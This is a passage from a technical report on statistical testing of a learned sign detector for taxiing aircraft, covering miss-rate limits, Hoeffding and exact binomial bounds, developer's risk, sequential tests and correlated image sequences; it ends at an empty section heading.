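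The closest predecessor is the study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which covers the same aircraft, signs and 12 images. It requires 5 hits and allows a miss probability up to 0.19 per image, well above Pai's 0.124. The more lenient voting rule explains part of the difference, but the table above gives a limit of only 0.1725 for 5 hits. At 0.19, the binomial sum is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the effective objective and happens to equal the allocation before halving.

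Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation to the binomial when events are rare. Pai objects that they gave little justification for it, despite acknowledging that a binomial distribution is more precise, and also finds the case for requiring 5 hits weak. The first objection is reasonable, since 12 images are few and a miss probability near 0.2 is not small. But the approximation alone probably doesn't explain the high figure. A Poisson distribution with the same average number of misses assigns a higher probability to sequences with many misses than the binomial does, so using it for the misses should have produced a limit below 0.1725.

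The second objection also applies to Pai to some extent. The graph shows that 5, 6 and 7 hits can all meet the objective if the network is good enough, and Pai picks 6 without arguing that it is better than 5. Choosing between them would require a model of false alarms.

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A function is lost when the equipment that provides it is unavailable, but an alert can also be missing when all the equipment works, because the network didn't recognise the sign. This failure matters most for a learned component. The earlier study also called the voting rule "tracking" and assigned it to the braking controller. Pai treats it as part of the detector, so the 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the network and the voting rule together.

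### False alarms, confusable signs and robustness

The allocation of 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers every malfunction of the detector, including false confirmations, but Pai uses all of it for missed signs. If false confirmations took up half, 1 × 10⁻⁴ would remain for misses and the limit would drop from 0.124 to 0.111. The design target of 0.1 would still be below the limit, but by 0.011 instead of 0.024. Pai suggests a multinomial model, which handles more than two outcomes per image, as a way to include false alarms later.

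The derivation also assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. This removes the most likely source of false alarms, since airports have many other signs. Other assumptions are that the camera is calibrated, firmly mounted and working normally, and that the image data arrive uncorrupted and in the right order. Failures of these parts would need their own share of the safety objective.

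Robustness, the ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal images, is also missing. Machine-learning researchers usually measure it separately from performance on ordinary inputs. Pai argues that a safety assessment should count both kinds of failure against the same limit, and proposes splitting the generalisation error into one part for abnormal inputs and another for the rest. The 0.124 would then have to cover both parts. If misses on abnormal images accounted for 0.03, for example, only 0.094 would be left for ordinary ones, which is less than the current design target.

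## How tolerance and margin of safety set the number

If a test is large enough, the measured miss rate will rarely fall 2.4 percentage points or more below the true rate. If the sign detector misses 10% of the images in such a test, its true miss rate is therefore probably below the limit of 12.4%. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples the test needs.

### Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed detector

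Suppose that a developer finishes a detector and then tests it on n independent samples that played no part in its development. Its true miss probability is p and its measured miss rate is p̂. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the two rates differ by the tolerance ε or more. The right side is a ceiling on that probability, which falls exponentially as n grows. To keep the ceiling at or below a chosen error probability δ, the developer needs

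n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The true miss probability doesn't appear in this formula, so the developer can calculate n before knowing anything about how good the detector is.

The formula divides by ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of samples n. The square is there because the chance variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of n.

The 2 in ln(2/δ) allows for errors in both directions, since the measured miss rate can be too high or too low. Only a measured rate that is too low is dangerous, and ln(1/δ) is enough to cover that error alone. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives both versions and notes that people usually want the one-sided bound. Pai uses the two-sided version, which requires about 10% more samples in the main example.

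### Why the inequality holds

Seldin's proof has four steps. Let D be the expected number of misses in the test, np, minus the actual number. The measured miss rate is too low by at least ε when D is at least nε.

1. For any positive number λ, D is at least nε exactly when e^(λD) is at least e^(λnε). This replaces D, which can be negative, with a quantity that is always positive.
2. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a value a with a probability of at most its mean divided by a. The probability in question is therefore at most the mean of e^(λD) divided by e^(λnε).
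3. D is a sum of n contributions, one from each sample, so e^(λD) is a product of n factors. The samples are independent, so the mean of this product equals the product of the n separate means. Each of these is at most e^(λ²/8), by a result known as Hoeffding's lemma.
4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²).

The same argument works for a measured rate that is too high, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor of 2.

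The third step fails if the samples aren't independent. Seldin stresses that dependence affects the measurement as well as the proof, because the measured average may never approach the true one, however many samples there are. The detector must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test results, so applying the formula to training data requires an additional step.

The 8 in Hoeffding's lemma comes from the largest possible variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, which is 1/4 and occurs when a detector misses half the time. A detector that misses 10% of the time has a variance of only 0.09, but the inequality gives the same sample size for both. Pai calls this sample size a pessimistic worst case, and other bounds require fewer samples.

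### The calculation for the sign detector

Pai sets the tolerance to a fraction of the distance between the design target and the limit:

ε = S_M × (0.124 − 0.1)

The fraction S_M is the margin of safety. With S_M = 0.5, the tolerance is 0.012. Pai chooses δ = 10⁻³, so ln(2/δ) is 7.601, and dividing by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,392.02. The test therefore needs 26,393 images, and the detector may miss at most 2,639 of them.

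| Margin of safety S_M | Tolerance ε | Samples needed | Highest true miss rate if the test gives 0.1 | Chance of a missed sign at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 6,599 | 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 26,393 | 0.112 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 105,569 | 0.106 | 0.73 × 10⁻⁴ |

The name "margin of safety" is misleading, because a smaller S_M is more cautious. At S_M = 1, the tolerance equals the whole distance to the limit. Above 1, the calculation no longer rules out, at the chosen confidence, that a detector could pass the test with a true miss rate beyond the limit.

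All 26,393 images must contain a sign. If one image in 20 from the taxiing aircraft shows a sign, the developer has to collect about 528,000 images. The images must also be independent, so a few long videos of the same signs don't meet this requirement.

A developer who can't obtain that many images must accept a larger tolerance or lower confidence, because, as Seldin points out, any two of n, ε and δ determine the third. With 10,000 images, keeping δ at 10⁻³ raises the tolerance to 0.0195, which means an S_M of about 0.81. Keeping the tolerance at 0.012 raises δ to 0.11, which lowers the confidence to 89%.

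The sample size also depends strongly on the design target. Lowering the target from 0.10 to 0.09 would widen the distance to the limit from 0.024 to 0.034 and roughly halve the sample, to 13,151 images. Raising the target to 0.11 would nearly triple the original sample, to 77,561. A developer who can train a better detector can therefore test it on fewer images.

The safety objective affects the sample size more than it affects the limit. Doubling the objective cuts the sample size to about 10,500 images, and halving it raises the sample size to over 120,000. An error of a factor of two in the fault tree changes the limit by little more than a tenth, but it can make the test several times too small.

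### What the margin of safety buys

If the measured miss rate is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.012, the true rate is at most 0.112 with 99.9% confidence. Putting 0.112 into the binomial sum for the 12-image voting rule gives a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ that the system fails to confirm a sign, which is about half the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The unused half could cover failures that the calculation leaves out:

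- False confirmations share the same allocation, and could use up slightly less than half of it.
- Abnormal images, such as those from a dirty or dazzled camera, may cause additional misses. The per-image miss rate can rise by another 0.012 before it reaches the limit.
- Conditions at airports may change after the test. Pai warns that the miss probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.
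- The 12 images of one sign aren't independent. If something hid the sign from the network in all 12 images on one approach in 10,000, this alone would use up the unused half.

These can't all use the whole reserve. The last one is especially worrying, because an approach on which every image fails adds directly to the system's failure probability but barely changes the per-image miss rate. If one approach in 1,000 failed this way, that alone would put the failure probability at five times the objective.

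Pai doesn't derive the value of 0.5 and explains only why S_M shouldn't be too large. A tolerance wider than the distance between target and limit would defeat the purpose of the test. An S_M of 0.5 leaves about half of the objective unused, but this match is partly a coincidence. An S_M of 0.25 leaves 63% unused, and even a perfectly precise test would leave only 75%, because a detector that misses exactly 10% of images already uses a quarter of the objective.

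Working in the opposite direction would make more sense. The developer would first estimate how much of the objective to reserve for other failures, then find the highest miss rate that the remainder allows, and set the tolerance to the difference between that rate and the design target. Reserving exactly half of the objective this way gives an S_M of about 0.47 and a test of about 30,000 images. The estimate would involve judgement, but reviewers could see what the reserve was for and argue about it.

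### Choosing the error probability

Pai describes δ = 10⁻³ as "proportional to the order of magnitude" of the safety objective. This is ambiguous because the objective could be the whole system's, which is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or the detector's share, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Setting δ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ would raise the sample size to 31,981.

The error probability is the chance that the developer draws the wrong conclusion from a test, while the safety objective is a rate of failure in use, which applies to every taxi operation for as long as the system is in service. The developer could draw the wrong conclusion because, for instance, the sample contained unusually few difficult images. That mistake would affect every aircraft with this detector.

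Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give an argument for linking the two. They imagine an expert who believes, with confidence 1 − x, that a system's probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The expert's overall probability that the system will fail next time is then

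(1 − x) · y + x = x + y − xy

This is never less than x, so the doubt about a claim must be smaller than the failure rate the expert wants to guarantee. For example, an expert who wants to guarantee 10⁻³ from a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in that claim. At 95% confidence, the result would be above 0.05 even if the claim were 10⁻⁹.

By this argument, Pai's δ is too large. With x = 10⁻³ and y = 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, the sum is 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than five times the objective. δ would have to be below about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, which would use up the whole reserve that the margin of safety created. The test would then need about 34,600 images.

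There are good reasons not to apply the argument so literally. The x in the formula is a degree of belief, while δ is the long-run error rate of a test procedure, and converting one into the other requires assumptions about how good the detector was likely to be before the test. The worst case, in which the detector misses every sign, is also implausible once it has found 90% of the signs in more than 26,000 images. Bishop and colleagues call the result very conservative and too strict for practical use when it rests on prior belief alone, but it improves quickly with evidence. An expert who starts with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 0.0005 can at first guarantee only 0.0105, but 50 demands without a failure bring this down to 0.00057.

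The margin of safety further weakens the case for linking. In Pai's calculation, δ limits the chance that the measured rate is off by 0.012, but a detector at the limit of 0.124 can pass only if the measured rate is off by at least 0.024. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is no more than e^(−2 × 26,393 × 0.024²), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. With δ = 0.05 and the same tolerance, it would still be at most 4 × 10⁻⁷. Wrong labels or unrepresentative images are far more likely than such an error to let an unsafe detector pass.

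Other fields choose the two numbers separately. NASA asks for 90% detection of flaws with 95% confidence, and the 95% is simply a widespread convention. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ with a δ of 0.05, which is 50 million times larger. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability for an AI system, since this is a value judgement, and a statistical procedure to check whether the system complies. They use the symbol δ for the acceptable failure probability, which makes the two numbers easy to confuse. Safety standards offer little help, and Bishop and colleagues observe that IEC 61508 gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be in its failure probabilities.

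Choosing δ separately therefore seems reasonable, as long as the developer explains the choice. It doesn't affect the cost much either way. With the tolerance at 0.012, the numbers are:

| Error probability δ | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 12,809 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 18,397 |
| 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 26,393 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9999% | 50,378 |

Between the first row and the last, δ becomes 50,000 times smaller, but the sample size doesn't quite quadruple. Halving the tolerance would increase the sample size slightly more than that.

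Under Hoeffding's inequality, the required n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, because the bound on the probability of a large error falls exponentially with n. Seldin compares this with Chebyshev's inequality, an older result that uses only the variance. Chebyshev's bound falls in proportion to 1/n, so the required n grows in proportion to 1/δ. With the same tolerance, the same δ and the worst-case variance of 1/4, the sign detector would need about 1.7 million images under Chebyshev's inequality.

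### Additive and relative tolerance

The tolerance in Hoeffding's inequality is additive, so ε = 0.012 allows the true miss rate to be up to 0.012 above the measured one, whatever the measured rate is. This is about a tenth of the sign detector's limit, but it would be twelve times the limit for a detector that had to stay below 0.001. Even if that detector missed nothing in all 26,393 images, Hoeffding's inequality would only show that its true miss rate was below 0.012.

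McGrath and Burke therefore recommend stating the tolerance for rare events as a fraction of the probability itself, between 0.1 and 0.5. They show that a fixed margin can be too narrow or too wide. A fixed margin of 0.0004, planned without any assumption about the true probability, takes about 6 million samples. If the true probability is 0.1, the resulting interval runs from 0.0996 to 0.1004, and a far smaller sample would have been enough. If the true probability is one in a million, the interval runs from 0 to 0.000401, so its upper end is about 400 times the true value. Planning with the correct probability doesn't help if the margin is too wide. With a fixed margin of 0.04, the usual formula gives a sample size of 3 for a probability of 0.001, and of 1 for a probability of 0.0001.

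Pai's formula avoids this problem if the design target scales with the limit. The tolerance is a fraction of the distance between them, so if both become ten times smaller, the tolerance does too. The table below uses the sign detector's proportions, with the design target at about 81% of the limit, S_M at 0.5 and δ at 10⁻³. The last column gives the zero-miss number at the same confidence.

| Limit p′ | Tolerance ε | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Zero-miss number |
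|---|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 0.012 | 26,393 | 53 |
| 0.0124 | 0.0012 | about 2.6 million | 554 |
| 0.00124 | 0.00012 | about 264 million | 5,568 |

The two columns give sample sizes for different tests, since only the larger test allows misses, up to 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the images. Each time the limit becomes ten times smaller, the zero-miss number becomes about ten times larger and Hoeffding's number a hundred times larger.

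Much of that growth comes from the inequality's assumption of worst-case variance, which becomes less realistic as misses become rarer. McGrath and Burke's planning formula instead uses the variance implied by the expected probability. For a relative margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, it gives about 3,500 samples for a probability of 0.1, 38,000 for 0.01 and 380,000 for 0.001.

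## Sharper bounds and the chance that a good detector passes

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images than the sign detector's test needs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of its test images, and the developer wants to conclude with 99.9% confidence that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. The required number of images depends on how the developer calculates the bound.

| Method | Images needed | Test results it covers |
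|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 26,393 | any score from 0 to 1 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 23,986 | any score from 0 to 1 |
| Chernoff, with relative entropy | 9,237 | any score from 0 to 1 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | about 7,730 | any score from 0 to 1 |
| Normal approximation | 6,596 | hits and misses, large samples only |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | about 6,500 | hits and misses |

All six methods assume that the images are independent and come from a single distribution, and that the detector was fixed before the test. The exact calculation supports the same claim as Pai's, at the same confidence, with about a quarter of the images. If one image in 20 shows a sign, the developer has to collect about 130,000 images instead of 528,000.

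### Where the extra images go

The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality reduces the required sample size by only 9%. Most of the excess arises because the inequality assumes the worst-case variance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) likewise describes tests based on Hoeffding's inequality as too conservative when the scores vary little.

The Chernoff bound corrects this with a small change to the proof in the previous section. In the third step, Hoeffding's lemma replaced each sample's mean by the ceiling e^(λ²/8), which holds for any p. For a hit-or-miss result, the mean can be written down exactly in terms of p. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, keeps the exact expression and then chooses the best λ. If the true miss probability is p, the chance of a measured rate of q or lower, for any q below p, is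 then at most

e^(−n · KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The developer needs n ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(q‖p) images, where KL(q‖p) is the relative entropy, a measure of how different the probabilities q and p are. For q = 0.1 and p = 0.112, the relative entropy is 0.000748, while the corresponding term in Hoeffding's inequality, 2ε², is 0.000288. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires 2.6 times as many images. Langford also points out that KL(q‖p) is never less than 2(p − q)², so Hoeffding's inequality follows from the Chernoff bound and can't require fewer images.

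The saving is much larger when misses are rare. To show a limit of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence, one-sided Hoeffding needs about 3.45 million images even if the detector misses none of them. The Chernoff bound needs 6,905, the same as the zero-miss number. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) states more generally that when a test has no errors, a bound that accounts for the smaller variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

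The Chernoff bound still overestimates the risk because it relies on Markov's inequality instead of adding up the binomial probabilities. With 6,500 images and a true miss rate of 0.112, the chance of 650 or fewer misses is just under 0.001, but the Chernoff bound gives an upper limit of 0.0077. A computer can compute the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to use anything else when each result is a hit or a miss. The simpler formulas remain useful for rough planning and proofs.

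### When the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation treats the number of misses as if it followed a bell curve. It works well in this example, giving 6,596 images, slightly more than the exact test needs. That figure uses the variance at 0.112, the miss rate the developer wants to rule out. The Wald formula uses the variance at the measured rate, 0.1, and gives 5,969 images. This is too few, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.112 would then pass with a probability of about 0.0015 instead of 0.001.

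The approximation gets worse when the test is small or misses are rare, because the binomial distribution is then lopsided. One criterion in NIST's online statistics handbook is that both n·p′ and n(1 − p′) should be at least 5. This requires at least 50 samples for a limit of 0.1 and 500 for a limit of 0.01. The demonstration with 29 cracks doesn't meet this criterion, since a method with a miss rate of 0.1 would miss only 2.9 of them on average.

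In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) simulated each of several bounds a million times per setting. Unless the sample was large, the bound based on the normal approximation didn't always reach its stated confidence, especially when the true mean was small. Langford calls taking two standard deviations on either side "a relic of times when computational effort was expensive".

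### Scores between 0 and 1

Some tests give each image a score instead of a hit or a miss. If an image contains several signs, for example, the score might be the fraction the detector misses. The exact binomial calculation doesn't apply to such scores, but a closely related one does.

Bentkus, in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, proved that the chance of an extreme total from independent scores with a limited range is at most a constant times the corresponding chance for a series of coin tosses. All-or-nothing results are therefore the worst case, up to that constant. Bates and colleagues combine this result with the Chernoff bound. If the true mean score is p, the chance of a measured mean of q or lower is at most the smaller of two numbers:

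e^(−n · KL(q‖p)) and e · Pr(Bin(n, p) ≤ ⌈nq⌉)

Bin(n, p) is the number of misses in n hit-or-miss trials, ⌈nq⌉ is nq rounded up to a whole number, and the factor e is about 2.718. Both numbers are upper bounds on the same probability, so the developer can use the smaller one without lowering the confidence level. The upper confidence bound is the largest p at which this smaller number is still at least δ.

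In the example, the second number is smaller. Because of the factor e, the binomial probability has to fall below 0.00037 instead of 0.001, which requires about 1,200 more images than the exact test. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound succeeds whenever the two-sided Hoeffding bound does, whatever the variance. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound to choose settings for a trained model, and *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* applies it to LiDAR detectors, where the score is the share of each frame's accepted detections that are wrong.

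The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound doesn't get tighter when scores vary less than hits and misses would. The empirical Bernstein bound does, because it uses the variance estimated from the data. For hits and misses, it would need about 12,280 images in the example, compared with 7,730 for Hoeffding–Bentkus. But if the scores had the same mean of 0.1 and half the standard deviation, 0.15 instead of 0.3, it would need only about 4,880, while the number for Hoeffding–Bentkus would stay the same. Bates and colleagues recommend a newer bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for such scores, and the exact binomial calculation whenever the results are only hits and misses.

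### The developer's risk

The sample sizes calculated so far protect only against accepting a bad detector. They do not ensure that a good detector is likely to pass, which the developer also wants.

Pai's test allows 2,639 misses in 26,393 images. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 0.1 misses 2,639.3 images on average, so it passes about half the time. A larger test wouldn't raise that chance, because the limit would still equal the detector's average number of misses. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector needs a true miss rate of about 0.0976 or lower.

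This problem comes from using the design target as the pass mark. With the same number of images, an exact test against the limit of 0.124 would permit 3,107 misses, and a detector with a true rate of 0.1 would almost never have more than that. The developer would lose the reserve that the margin of safety was meant to provide, but could use a much smaller test. With 1,760 images, the exact test permits 176 misses, or 10%, at 99.9% confidence, so the same detector again passes only about half the time (52%). With 3,360 images, the test permits 358 misses, or 10.7%, and the detector passes 90% of the time.

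NIST's handbook gives a planning formula that includes both risks. If β is the accepted chance that a detector with true miss rate p fails, the formula is

n ≥ [ (z₁₋δ · √(p′(1 − p′)) + z₁₋β · √(p(1 − p))) / (p′ − p) ]²

Here z₁₋δ is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence, and z₁₋β is 1.28 for a 90% chance of passing. The second term is zero when β is one half, so a developer who leaves it out accepts a 50% chance of failing. For a true rate of 0.1, the formula gives 1,801 images for a 50% chance of passing and 3,418 for a 90% chance, slightly more than the exact test needs.

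The distance between the true miss rate and the limit, p′ − p, appears squared in the denominator. The next table shows the effect on exact tests against the limit of 0.124 at 99.9% confidence.

| True miss rate | Distance to the limit | Images for about a 90% chance of passing | Permitted misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.014 | 10,200 | 1,162 |
| 0.10 | 0.024 | 3,360 | 358 |
| 0.08 | 0.044 | 935 | 85 |
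| 0.05 | 0.074 | 290 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 0.104 | 114 | 4 |

Compared with a detector whose miss rate is 0.10, one at 0.05 needs less than a tenth as many test images, and one at 0.11 needs three times as many. If a detector is close to the limit, training it further may therefore take less work than running a test large enough for it to pass. The developer doesn't know the true miss rate when planning the test, but can estimate it from a separate set of images. A bad estimate changes only the chance of passing, not δ, as long as the developer fixes the sample size and the permitted number of misses before the test.

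Factories have long balanced these two risks when buyers inspect samples from a delivery. Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good delivery the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 0.05 as the customary producer's risk and 0.10 as the customary consumer's risk, so these plans accept one in ten bad deliveries. A buyer who accepts a bad delivery can switch suppliers next time, but a bad sign detector would affect every aircraft that uses it, so a much smaller consumer's risk seems right here.

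It also matters whether the trials must show that an instrument is good or that it is bad. Lu describes a test that rejects an instrument only if there is good evidence that its detection probability is below 0.95. With 20 trials, an instrument passes if it makes at least 17 detections. One that detects only 80% of targets passes 41% of the time, and one that detects 90% passes 87% of the time. The test rarely fails a good instrument, but passing is very weak evidence that an instrument reaches 0.95. Showing a detection probability of 0.95 at 95% confidence would take at least 59 trials, even with no misses.

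### A test with two thresholds

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, build both risks into a single procedure. Their main application is robustness: they estimate how often small random changes to an image make a network misclassify it. The procedure works equally well for misses. The user chooses a lower threshold θ₁, an upper threshold θ₂ and an error probability δ, and then draws

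N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

independent samples. The test answers "yes" if the measured rate is at most a cut-off between the thresholds, and "no" otherwise. If the true rate is at or below θ₁, the answer is "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ₂, the answer is "no" with at least the same probability. The formula comes from simplified Chernoff bounds, one for each kind of error, and the cut-off is where both errors need the same number of samples.

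For the sign detector, the natural choice is θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.124. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 13,115 images and a cut-off of 0.1126. The simplified bounds are rather loose, and the NIST formula with both risks at 0.001 gives about half as many images.

The test's error guarantees don't cover detectors whose true miss rate lies between the two thresholds. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.112, for example, would pass about 58% of the time. This is harmless for safety if θ₂ is the limit, because every detector in that range meets it. But Baluta and colleagues usually start from a required threshold θ and put the range above it, from θ to θ + η. A developer who sets θ to the safety limit could then easily pass a detector whose miss rate is slightly above the limit. The LiDAR study instead adds a third verdict, "not determined", for cases where the limit lies between the lower and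 upper confidence bounds.

### Stopping early

If a detector is much better than its limit, relatively few images are enough to show that it passes, and a test of fixed size wastes the rest. Baluta and colleagues therefore run a series of tests, starting with widely separated thresholds, which need few samples, and moving them closer together only if the answer is still unclear. They divide δ by the largest possible number of tests, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ. In one of their examples, the threshold is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.001 and δ is 0.01. Estimating the rate directly would take more than 55 million samples. If the true rate is 0.3, their method needs only 4,246 to conclude that it exceeds the threshold.

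A simple version of the test for the sign detector could check the results twice, with an error probability of 0.0005 at each check. The detector passes at the first check if it has 21 or fewer misses in 320 images. Otherwise the test continues to 3,680 images in total, and the detector passes if it has 391 or fewer misses overall. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05 passes at the first check 92% of the time. One with a true miss rate of 0.1 usually needs the full test, which is 320 images longer than the single test with the same 90% chance of passing.

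A test can even check the result after every image. Abraham Wald published the theory of such sequential tests in 1945, and they can be explained as a bet. A player starts with 1 coin and bets that the detector's miss rate is below the limit of 0.124. Each hit multiplies the player's money by 0.9/0.876, or about 1.027, and each miss multiplies it by 0.1/0.124, or about 0.806. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.124, gains and losses balance on average, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 coin into at least 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the player continues, and a worse detector makes that chance smaller. The developer can therefore stop and accept the detector as soon as the player has at least 1,000 coins, and the probability of wrongly accepting it is at most 0.001.

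With these bets, the player reaches 1,000 coins after about 2,450 images on average if the detector's true miss rate is 0.1, and after about 460 if it is 0.05. The bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas uses the same principle, but adjusts the size of each bet to the scores so far. The images have to come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, the player may reach 1,000 coins before the detector is tested on a difficult one.

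## What counts as one independent sample

An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots with a camera that takes ten images per second moves only about a metre and a half between images. Neighbouring images therefore show the same sign against the same background, in the same light and through the same dirt on the lens. If the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. The sample sizes in the previous sections assume independent samples, so a developer who counts every image as a sample can greatly overestimate the strength of a test.

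### Why misses come in runs

Tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, usually treats a detector's errors as independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019) call this unrealistic in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, because a detector's success depends mainly on the object and its surroundings, which hardly change between frames. In their example from KITTI, a public dataset of driving in Germany, a detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three frames and then found it again. It probably lost the car because the car was distant and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light.

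Suppose a tracker puts the probability that a car exists at 99.9%, and the detector misses an existing car 5% of the time. If misses are independent, the chance of missing an existing car three times in a row is 1 in 8,000, so three misses lower the tracker's probability to 11%. In a tracker that allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

How long errors persist depends on their cause. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) consider an automated car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain is the cause, they treat the errors as independent, given that it is raining. If the vehicle's surface reflects laser light unusually, the problem continues in every frame.

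Long runs of misses also seem more dangerous than scattered ones. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detecting another vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger effect on collisions.

### The effective sample size

The within-group correlation ρ measures how similar the results within one group are, for example within 12 images of the same sign. It is 0 if the results are independent, and 1 if the detector always gets all of a group right or all of it wrong. If the detector has a miss rate of p and has missed the sign in one image, the probability that it also misses it in another image of the same group is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 55%, compared with 10% if the results were independent.

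Correlation makes the number of misses vary more from one test to the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates the effect for repeated attempts by an AI model, and the same proof works for images. Each image contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of misses. In a group of m images, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρp(1 − p). The variance for the group is therefore

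m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent images that would measure the miss rate equally precisely:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Pai's test needs 26,393 images. If they come in groups of 12 with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5, so they provide about as much information as 4,060 independent images.

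| Correlation ρ | Design effect for groups of 12 | Effective size of 26,393 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26,393 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 12,568 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 4,060 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2,421 |
| 1 | 12 | 2,199 |

With 4,060 independent images and the same error probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 0.031 instead of 0.012. This is larger than the 0.024 gap between the design target and the limit. To restore the original precision at ρ = 0.5, the developer would need about 171,600 images from 14,300 approaches to a sign.

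Using a faster camera to take more images of the same sign adds little information. At ρ = 0.5, 12 images of one sign are equivalent to 1.85 independent images, and 120 are equivalent to 1.98. However many images there are, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of AI models.

In longer recordings, the correlation between two frames may fade as the time between them grows. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an approximation for exponential fading, in which k frames are worth about k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is the number of frames it takes for the correlation to fall to about 37%. If that takes one second, a minute of video at ten frames per second has 600 frames but is worth only about 30 independent ones. Even 30 may be too many, because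 a dirty lens or low sun can affect the entire minute.

The developer can estimate ρ from how much the number of misses varies between approaches. For 12 images with p = 0.1, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 1.04 if the images are independent and 2.65 if ρ = 0.5. The effective sample size corrects only the variance. Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson bound require independent results, so using 4,060 in either gives a rough estimate rather than a guarantee.

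The developer can get a guarantee by treating each approach as one sample and scoring it by the fraction of its images in which the detector misses the sign. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound applies to these scores. If the average score is 0.1, about 7,730 independent approaches are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the true per-image miss rate is at most 0.112, however strongly the images within each approach are correlated.

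### Whole recordings as units

Counting correlated measurements as separate ones is called pseudo-replication. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, avoids it by treating each video as one unit. No video contributes frames to both training and test data, and the study estimates uncertainty by resampling whole videos instead of frames.

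Editing images doesn't create new independent units either. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues used a German traffic-sign dataset with 1,307 series of 29 or 30 images, each series taken as a car approached a sign. They kept each series together when they split the data, and their test set had 392 series with 11,760 images. They then made 28 versions of each test series by adding simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other disturbances, which produced 329,280 images from the same 392 series.

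The different versions help test performance in bad weather, but they come from 392 real approaches. If a system failed on none of those, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 0.8% of such approaches.

### Frames and sequences in a LiDAR study

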